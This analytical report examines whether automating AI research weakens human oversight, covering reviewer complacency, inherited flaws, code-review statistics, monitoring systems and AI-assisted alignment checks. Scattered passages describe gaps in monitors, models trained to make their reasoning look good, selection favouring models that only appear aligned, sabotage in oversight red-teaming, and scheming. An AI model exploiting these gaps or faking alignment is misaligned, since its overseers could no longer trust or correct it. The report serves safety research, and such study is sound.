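Supervision is harder still when the automatic system has better judgement than its supervisor. Bainbridge pointed out that a company installs such a system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Researchers face the same difficulty if they rely on a model to choose experiments because it chooses better than they do.

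Each of Bainbridge's remedies would require a company to give up some of the acceleration from automating AI research. She suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Where they must monitor the computer's decisions in detail, she says the computer should work by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. In an AI laboratory, researchers would write some of the code themselves, and agents would use methods that the staff understand.

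Bainbridge adds that automatic systems that rarely fail may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice. This complicates Chan and colleagues' hopeful suggestion that AI systems might make fewer errors. Reviewers would have fewer errors to catch, but they would also become worse at catching the ones that remain.

### Complacency

Complacency is the habit of checking an automatic system less carefully than its reliability justifies. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experimental studies and finds that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automatic system for their attention. A researcher who directs ten agents while writing a paper is in that situation.

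Having only one task doesn't fully protect people from lapses in attention. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Some plants made operators keep a written log to make them pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

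Tools that raise alerts can make this worse if the alerts are often false. In his talk, Lermen suggests that someone who has seen five false alerts is likely to press OK on the sixth. He also points out in his paper that a true alert does not tell staff how to fix the problem.

Reviewers of AI research may be less complacent than control-room operators. Reading code is more active than watching dials, and an agent that makes frequent mistakes gives its reviewer a reason to stay alert. Accountability helps too. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. A company could therefore reduce complacency by giving reviewers fewer agents to supervise and holding them responsible for what they approve. But both measures would slow the work, and reviewers have less reason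 to stay alert as agents improve.

### How a flaw reaches the next generation

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, uses the term "risk inheritance" for when a model passes a flaw to its successors. A learned flaw can spread through training data that the old model generated, survive later training of the same model, or reach a new model when developers combine models. After several stages of training, the flaw is hard to trace to its source or remove selectively.

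OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example of how this happens, explaining why the company's models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had trained models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when users asked for one, and the reward for that personality unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures in them. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, and it grew stronger when some of the models' own outputs became training data.

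In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, but the amount did not look alarming. The company traced the cause only after GPT-5.4 made the habit more obvious. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and its training data contained many mentions of goblins. OpenAI had to add an instruction telling the finished model to use the word less.

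This flaw was visible in the text, and both users and staff complained about it, yet it still reached another model. A tendency to report experiments slightly too favourably would be much harder to see. Automation also helped the investigation. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs with and without the creatures, and the comparison led investigators to the faulty reward.

Some researchers have worried about a more hidden channel, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* by telling a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and having it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. In one setup where the animal was the wolf, the student mentioned wolves 50% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up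 from 9%. The rate was only 13% when the researchers left out the standing instructions the student had seen in training.

The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues retrained the whole model instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on. They tested small models and could not examine OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, where earlier work had found the effect. Still, their results make this channel look less reliable than ordinary training data that visibly contains the flaw.

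An error in the training process can affect several models at once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, to the system that assigns rewards. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would weaken one of the main ways people check what the model is doing.

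Whether a flaw persists across AI generations depends on the chance of catching it in each one. If that chance is 70%, a flaw has about a 3% chance of getting through three generations of checks. If weaker checking lowers the chance of catching it to 30%, the flaw has about a 34% chance of getting through. This arithmetic assumes that each generation's checks are independent. But tests that miss a flaw once will probably miss it again, so the 3% figure is too low.

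Developers can make matters worse by keeping the models that do best on alignment tests, because some models do well by only looking aligned. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) simulates this process. Most of the strategies ended with deceptive models that scored well. Only a combination of improving evaluators and tests that adapted to the models produced significant gains on all three measures, which were fitness, deception and true value. The result depends on the rules chosen for the simulation, so it shows how selection could favour deception but not how often it would.

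The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors". No public case yet shows a dangerous aim passing through several generations of models. But Bodkin and colleagues note that a flaw in a trained model is expensive to fix, because the company has to retrain it. If the company has already used that model to build others, it may have to retrain those as well.

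## How much AI research do people still read and check?

No AI company publishes the share of its research that people still read and check. Companies do publish figures on how much of the work AI systems do and how often staff step in, and outside researchers have counted code reviews on open-source AI projects. These figures put some limits on the share, though each leaves something out.

### Who writes the code

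Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into production in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company considers the figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not credited to Claude include automatically generated files. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

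The volume of code matters at least as much for checking. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality, but reviewers still have to read the extra code. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need a full working day to read eight times as much at the same speed.

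The two figures also suggest that people now type very little of the code. If the fifth that Anthropic doesn't attribute to Claude were all handwritten, engineers would be typing 1.6 times as much as they did in 2024. That is hard to believe when one employee reports writing no code for about five months. Most of that fifth is probably code that Claude wrote without any record of its involvement, or files that software generated.

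Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, which implies that people still had to review at least some of the code in mid-2026. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes before they merge. When Anthropic tested it on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had written that code, so the test doesn't show how well Claude catches mistakes in code that Claude wrote.

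### Research that Claude "leads"

Code is only part of research. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of the whole research process Claude carries out, using a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the fourth level. More than 90% of the work had reached at least the third level, where AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured.

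Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin and colleagues point out that this doesn't require the person to understand the outputs. A researcher who only skims a summary before approving fits the definition as well as one who reads every line. The 26% of work that Claude leads could therefore most easily go unread, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of it people read. Around two-thirds of the work was at the third level, where a person directs Claude closely and probably has a fair idea of what it did.

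Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company grouped the tasks into 542 categories, some more detailed than others. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Written records may also miss what a researcher worked out alone or in conversation, which would make Claude's part look larger.

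The index also uses a threshold, counting a task towards the 26% only once it moves from the third level to the fourth. A modest change in how people work could therefore push many tasks past that threshold within a few months. The jump from under 1% to 26% is probably real, but people's daily involvement may have changed less than it suggests.

### How often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over about six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. The company counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

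An intervention shows that somebody was paying attention at some point. Bodkin and colleagues consider it the closest published proxy for understanding, but it doesn't distinguish someone who found a mistake by reading the code from someone who saw a crash and told the agent to try again. The remaining tasks, a little under half, succeeded without an intervention. The agent may have done everything well in those cases, or nobody may have looked.

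Anthropic's figures could also partly reflect less careful checking. Its staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, and Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. But a user who stops reading carefully will make fewer corrections, so her sessions may look more successful. Outside tests confirm that the models improved a lot over this period, which probably explains most of the change. These records can't show how much of the rest, if any, comes from inattention.

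Researchers also have more agents to follow. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days, or about 25 hours, for every human workday. A researcher who spent the whole workday watching one agent at a time would see about a third of that. This comparison somewhat overstates the burden, since an agent may spend part of its time waiting for programs to finish, and people can read a log faster than an agent produces it.

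Use of agents also varies widely between researchers. The median researcher at OpenAI uses more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices customers pay, while those in the top tenth each use more than $7,000. If output is proportional to computing use, a researcher in the top tenth has at least ten times as much to check as the median researcher.

People may also be learning less about each other's work. OpenAI reports that researchers post fewer questions in a main technical help channel. Fewer people attend the office hours where teams help with experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee said that small favours between colleagues used to create "a little mutual awareness", which asking Claude does not. A colleague who helps to fix a broken experiment learns what it is for and may notice something wrong with it. Agents provide that help faster,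 but nobody measures how much of this awareness and checking is lost.

Some researchers say they have mostly stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote in a statement on AI risk that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also quote roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier, but now had little choice but to have another copy of the model read it. These are only two people, and those who write public statements about risk are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. Still, both describe their own workplace, and a change within one or two model generations would fit the timing of the company figures.

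The journalist Kelsey Piper expects this to go much further. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026), she describes a near future in which people mostly read AI-written reports about work they can't follow, and the next report arrives before they finish the last. She argues that faster automation means "necessarily less and less human oversight". The figures so far suggest that people are doing a smaller share of the work themselves, but they don't establish that oversight must fall with it.

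### What people see of the agents' work

Companies now use AI systems to monitor their agents, so people only have to look at a few suspicious cases. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, a monitoring system checks every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which people see about 50.

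Business Today adds that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. If that is the same count, the agents produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and this process brings roughly one in every one to two million to a person's attention. Researchers also read their own agents' transcripts, so people read more than this in total. For the rest, they depend on AI systems to pick the cases that matter.

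These monitors look mainly for dangerous behaviour. An agent that honestly misreads an experiment and reports a false result would probably not set them off, because it has done nothing forbidden. A company could therefore monitor every action and still have a low legible share.

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI examined the arrangements around such agents, including the people who review their code, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. They applied three methods that engineers use to find hazards in aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a generic AI company, which they based on public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The methods are designed to find problems that arise when parts of a system interact, even if each part works correctly.

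The analysis found that monitoring can come too late. OpenAI uses a powerful reasoning model to monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the review arrives about 30 minutes after the work, when a colleague may already have approved and merged the change. The analysis describes Anthropic's monitoring as happening after the fact too, with people reading about 30 summaries a week. Anthropic's September figures, however, include a monitor that acts before the agent does. Another problem is that when a company introduces a new model, the monitor keeps applying rules based on the old model's habits until somebody updates them.

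Reviews are also less independent than they look, because an agent sends its code with its own explanation of what it did and why. The reviewer reads the explanation first and tends to accept the stated intention. If an agent writes that it removed a slow, redundant test, the reviewer will probably check that the test was slow, when the important question is whether it was redundant.

Over months, agents also write more of the tests and documentation that reviewers use to decide what normal code looks like. If the agents share a blind spot, it can end up in the tests that should reveal it. Meanwhile, staff grant more exceptions to the rules on what agents may do and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, though each decision may be sensible by itself.

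The analysis identifies ways that checking could fail, but it doesn't measure how often those failures happen. It relies on companies' descriptions of their systems, and actual practice may be better or worse. One of its methods also assumes that people are doing their best under pressure. That assumption fails if an agent is deliberately trying to get around its controls, so the analysis may understate the danger from a misaligned system.

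### Code review on open-source projects

The best measurements of human review come from outside the companies. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 GitHub code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They looked at pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before someone merges them. They compared early 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026, using a sample of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter.

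The study identified AI-written changes from the traces that coding tools leave, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author, an account belonging to a coding agent, or a standard prefix in the name of a branch (a working copy of the code). By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had such traces. The true share is higher, because some tools leave no trace by default and some projects combine changes in a way that erases the traces. The growth in contributors' output also suggests undetected use. Among 337 regular contributors, those with traces of AI submitted about three times as much code per quarter as in early 2024, and even those without traces submitted 2.3 times as much.

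A person other than the author reviewed about the same share of pull requests without AI traces in June 2026 (79%) as in early 2024 (77–78%). The rate for those with AI traces was typically about eight points lower. However, this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors, so it comes mostly from a few projects that merge many AI-written changes with little review.

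Review rates are worse for 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, usually with automated tools. Bodkin and colleagues didn't classify how much these accounts used AI. People reviewed about half of the accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes grew from 5% to 15%. In projects that were active throughout the study, people reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, close to the 2024 level, so much of the fall comes from projects that joined or became busier later.

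Across the three groups combined, the share of merged changes that people reviewed fell moderately, from about 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. But the number of changes merged with no human review rose from about 4,000 a month to 16,000, partly because more projects in the sample were active.

Reviewers also write fewer comments per line of code. The table gives the rates for merged changes that a person reviewed. The first two rows follow from the totals Bodkin and colleagues publish.

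| | Early 2024, ordinary accounts | June 2026, no AI traces | June 2026, AI traces | June 2026, high-volume accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 | 732 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.59 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 0.80 |

Review comments per line of code fell by 54% for changes without AI traces and by 64% for those with them, mostly because the changes got larger. The average change grew by 65% or more, while reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each one. New projects joining the sample don't explain the fall, because 332 projects that were active throughout show a similar decline.

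Comments are a weak measure of how well reviewers understand code. A reviewer can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment, or correct the spelling of a variable without knowing what the program does. If AI-written code contains fewer small mistakes, or an automated reviewer catches them first, people will have less to comment on. Discussion may also have moved into chats with agents, which GitHub doesn't record. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which nobody needs to read closely.

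But comments are still some evidence. Earlier research that Bodkin and colleagues cite found that participation in reviews predicts fewer defects after release, and that reviewers say their main difficulty is understanding the change. A fall of more than half therefore fits with reviewers paying less attention but doesn't prove it. Bodkin and colleagues treat a change in such measures as a reason to look more closely, and they say that stable measures don't show good understanding.

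They illustrate this with a fictional team whose software picks the best model from a batch of experiments. Someone had reviewed every pull request, and all the tests passed. The team's leader says the software leaves experiments that stop early out of the ranking. In fact it fills in their missing scores with the median of the other experiments, so an unfinished run could win. Counting reviews would not have revealed the leader's mistake.

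Open-source projects may differ from the companies building the most advanced systems. Company staff use stronger models and more agents, which could make their review less thorough, but they also answer to managers, work on code their employer depends on and may face stricter approval rules. The GitHub figures are evidence of what happens to review when the amount of code grows quickly, but at most a rough guide to review at these companies.

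### Estimating the legible share

Published figures don't establish how much of Anthropic's production code people understand. The share would be below 20% if nobody understood the code that Claude wrote, and could be close to 100% if somebody understood all of it.

The GitHub rates can narrow this range a little, if we assume that they apply at Anthropic. Suppose that people there review 71% of Claude's changes, the June rate for open-source changes with AI traces, and that they understand everything they review but nothing else that Claude wrote. If the remaining fifth of the code is all handwritten, the legible share is about 77%. If they understand only half of what they review, it is about 48%. Researchers who direct an agent closely may understand its work without a formal review, which would raise both numbers. Code for experiments, which Anthropic's 80% figure leaves out, probably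 gets less review and would lower them.

People plausibly still read and check about half or more of production code in mid-2026, though this is a guess based on the habits of a different population. The share was probably higher two years earlier, when engineers wrote nearly all the code themselves. The size of the drop matters for the link between research speed and checking, but the published figures don't show it.

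The figures companies choose to publish mostly describe output and monitoring. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues call the companies' reporting on automation "incomplete and uneven". They note that current legal requirements either don't adequately cover AI systems used in a company's own research or don't specify which indicators to report. Bodkin and colleagues found no company that publishes a measure of whether its staff understand what agents produce.

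A company could get a first estimate of the legible share of its code from a lighter version of the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. A random sample of 100 merged changes would give the share to within about ten percentage points, and repeating the audit every few months would show whether the share is falling as automation increases.

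## How well can people judge AI-written code and research?

Auditing a sample of merged changes would show how much of a company's code its staff understand, but not whether they would notice a bad change. In their March paper, Chan and colleagues said it was unclear how often human reviewers miss errors that AI systems introduce. Experiments from 2026 answer parts of that question, mostly with small samples and models that companies have since replaced.

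### Learning from code that AI wrote

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help affects developers' understanding of unfamiliar code. They recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

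The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.010). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished it.

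The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. This is a concern for code review, because reviewers have to notice errors as well as follow what the code does. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. This breakdown is weaker evidence than the overall gap, because they did not plan it in advance and the quiz had only 14 questions.

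They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
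| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the top half of the table averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom half averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The two best scorers let the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood what it had written. If that result holds up, engineers could have AI write their code and still understand it, though these two people took about a quarter longer than those who simply delegated. It may not hold up, because two people is a very small sample, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the curious ones might have scored well anyway.

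The trial measured how people learn something new, which is relevant to experts too, because a codebase that agents rewrote last month is new even to the people who built the previous version. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents than with their chat assistant, because directing an agent takes less thought than composing questions. They gave the quiz straight after the task, so the trial can't show how much either group remembered a month later.

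In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. In the next, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved this by moving to another recruitment platform and recording screens. The same problem could affect a company that follows Bainbridge's advice to keep operators in practice. If it told its researchers to write some code by hand every week, it might need to check that they did.

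### Code that passes its tests

When nobody reads a code change closely, automated tests often determine whether it is accepted. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares such tests with the judgement of maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into an open-source project. The tests come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, where a model's solution counts as correct if it passes. METR asked four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

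The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of these changes were only verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which matters little for safety. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem, so by reading the code the maintainers found faults that the tests had missed.

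METR estimated how inconsistent the maintainers' judgments were by slipping in 47 human-written code changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, and part of the shortfall may be because standards have changed since. The maintainers rated about 85% of these code changes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over details.

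METR's study shows that maintainers object to many changes that pass tests, but it had no answer key, so it doesn't show how many faults they overlook. A reviewer can be fussy about details and still miss a serious bug. The maintainers' task was also fairly easy. The human-written solutions in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, far fewer than the typical AI-written change that Bodkin and colleagues found on GitHub. Reviewers may well miss a flaw in several hundred lines that they would catch in 17.

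METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise the change after the first review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found weak signs that test scores were improving faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR included only models that were leading at release.

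### Research that experts rejected

Papers have no equivalent of a test suite, so developers of AI research systems have submitted their systems' papers to peer review. In September, Chan and colleagues cited an AI-written paper that passed review at a workshop of a leading conference. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that it was one of three the developers submitted, and that developers can submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

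Peer review is also unreliable for papers written by people. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line of a paper. A flawed result that reads well could pass such a review whether a person or a model wrote it.

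Kirgis and colleagues wanted reviewers who knew the subject better, so they took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU time for experiments, and could not see the original papers. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's version.

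Both authors rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas similar to the authors' own early approaches, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

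The engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken GPU environments and produced complete manuscripts. People stepped in only for a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Before seeing any results, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. A reviewer with the same expectation would look for broken code and might miss a badly chosen dataset.

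Both graders were confident in their verdicts, so the study shows people judging AI research successfully. But they were about as well placed to do it as anyone could be, having spent months on the same question, and the flaws were plain to them. An AI company can't supply a reviewer like that for thousands of experiments, since having someone work on each question for months would defeat the purpose of automating it. Each paper also had only one grader, who knew that an AI system had written it and might have preferred their own approach. The study therefore can't show whether a second expert would have agreed, though Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews for others to judge.

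The agents' writing made the graders' work harder. Nguyen found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important", even after the agents had rewritten their papers to make them more accessible. Writing this bad makes each review take more work, even when the reviewer is capable of judging the result.

The study has some evidence on whether AI could help the reviewer. The agents could get reviews from another copy of the model and from outside AI tools. The copy never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and its final reviews raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. But it listed them alongside many minor complaints and didn't indicate which were fatal. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. The copy's list could still save a human expert time, because ranking ten possible flaws is easier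 than finding them, but nobody tried this in the study. Both papers were bad, so it's also unclear whether the copy would recommend accepting a good one.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw similar failures, but their sample is still only two questions. They disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the study. They plan to test stronger models, including Opus 5. Stronger models would probably write better papers, but the remaining flaws would be harder to see.

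### Planting errors on purpose

The most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch flaws is to plant some and count how many they find. Chan and colleagues propose a version called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to undermine the company's research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether its usual oversight catches the attempt. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mainly tests automated oversight and not the understanding of the people involved, but a company could test human reviewers the same way.

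A company could get a useful estimate of its reviewers' catch rate by planting 50 flaws. If the reviewers found 35, the estimate would be 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. The chance that a flaw survives several generations of models depends heavily on this rate. To test whether AI assistance helps reviewers, with a good chance of telling a 70% catch rate from an 85% one, the company would need about 120 planted flaws for reviewers with the assistance and another 120 for those without it.

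The result would still depend on how realistic the flaws were. A mistake that an engineer invents quickly may be easier to spot than one that a model makes because it overlooked something the tests also don't cover. Reviewers who know about the exercise may also read more carefully than usual.

### A record too long to read

Some AI work is too long for experts to review without AI. After the July incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, plus about 1,300 extremely long transcripts.

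Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours in total, but reading the messages alone would have taken 194 hours at ten seconds each. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free, and said they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

They had advantages that an everyday reviewer lacks. They knew that something had gone wrong and roughly when, they could question OpenAI's staff and request more data, and they specialized in how AI systems misbehave. But they still had to rely on AI systems to find the passages worth reading, and they were unlikely to see anything those systems missed.

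### Checking without reading

In mathematics, mathematicians and models can get around this problem by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a small program to check every step. If the program accepts a proof, it doesn't matter who wrote it or whether anyone has followed the argument.

In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have AI models solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and published the attempts. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company said that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review.

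In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in fields ranging from geometry to cryptography, and this time it supplied Lean proofs. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the solutions using about $2,000 of computing at an earlier model's prices. People then prepared manuscripts with Astra's help, and Astra translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript is 249 pages long. The Lean files contain no uses of "sorry", the word that marks a step as unproved. Without these files, OpenAI would have needed specialists in each field to work through the arguments.

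Someone still has to read the statement of each theorem. *AI for Mathematics*, an online digest, uses the term "semantic review" for checking that a formal statement captures the intended mathematics. Suppose a programmer wants a proof that a program sorts lists correctly, but the formal statement says only that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement. A reviewer must also check that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions, because Lean allows them. Both checks usually take far less reading than the proof itself, so a person can do them carefully.

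Very little AI research works like this. Nobody can formally state what it means for a model to be helpful, or for a new training method to do no harm. The closest cases are narrow pieces of software, such as a faster version of a calculation that must give exactly the same answers as the old one.

A larger part of AI research resembles the code in METR's study. Kirgis and colleagues list many experiments in which agents improved a number that a computer could check, such as the time it takes to train a small language model to a given standard. A reviewer can confirm the number by rerunning the program, without reading the code. But unlike a proof, which covers every case the theorem describes, a measurement covers only the cases it samples. A change that makes training 10% faster might also alter how the model behaves in situations that no test includes.

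Open-ended research is the least like machine-checked proof. It includes choosing which hypotheses to test, deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognising that an approach has failed. The agents did worst at this work, and judging it took the most expertise. Much alignment research is of this kind, and not only because of the length of the record.

How far automation weakens checking therefore depends partly on which work companies automate. If most gains come from work that a computer can measure, progress could speed up a lot before human judgement becomes the weak point. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined numbers. A new training recipe usually involves both. A company can measure whether the recipe raises test scores, but somebody still has to work out why and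 what else it has changed.

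## Can AI systems check alignment in place of people?

The main objection to the claim that automation weakens alignment checking is that it could also let a company do more checking. Agents that can run an experiment to make a model more capable can also run one to find out whether it deceives people. They could review each other's code and read logs that no person has time to read. If they did this well, the coupling between faster progress and weaker checking would be small or even negative.

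OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment plan depended on using AI systems to check alignment, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a version of this idea in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI systems can speed up work on capabilities and one in which they can speed up work on safety. He worries most about a world in which the capabilities loop runs at full speed while safety work still depends on a few slow humans, who would probably run out of time.

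Jan Leike, who co-wrote the Superalignment plan, proposed as a stepping stone an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He called this a minimum viable product for alignment. It should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, which could do the same research. People could stay involved by evaluating the work as agents produced it and intervening only when they found a problem.

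### Judging the work and judging the worker

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can read it and try to follow the arguments, which is output-focused. They can also look at the reputations of the professors who wrote it and at its peer review, which is process-focused.

Most judgements about a claim or piece of work depend on both its content and what is known about its source. A detective might believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because few people could invent a story that good. The same story from a superintelligent suspect would prove very little. Similarly, a manager who trusts an engineer's intentions only needs a review good enough to catch honest mistakes. Companies know less about the abilities and intentions of AI systems than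 about those of colleagues, so an AI system's work may need stricter review than identical work by a person.

People can use AI to strengthen both kinds of judgement. Methods that help them judge outputs are called scalable oversight. For example, agents can split a hard question into parts that a person can check, or two agents can argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Carlsmith isn't sure how far this can go, and doubts that a large team of ordinary crowd workers could assess new string theory even with AI systems debating it for them.

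To check the process, researchers can study how an AI system behaves on problems they can mark and extrapolate to those they can't. If they can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and see whether it also does well on level 2. Success suggests that it may also do well on level 3, but this is poor evidence if the model is scheming, meaning that it deliberately behaves well to hide its real aims.

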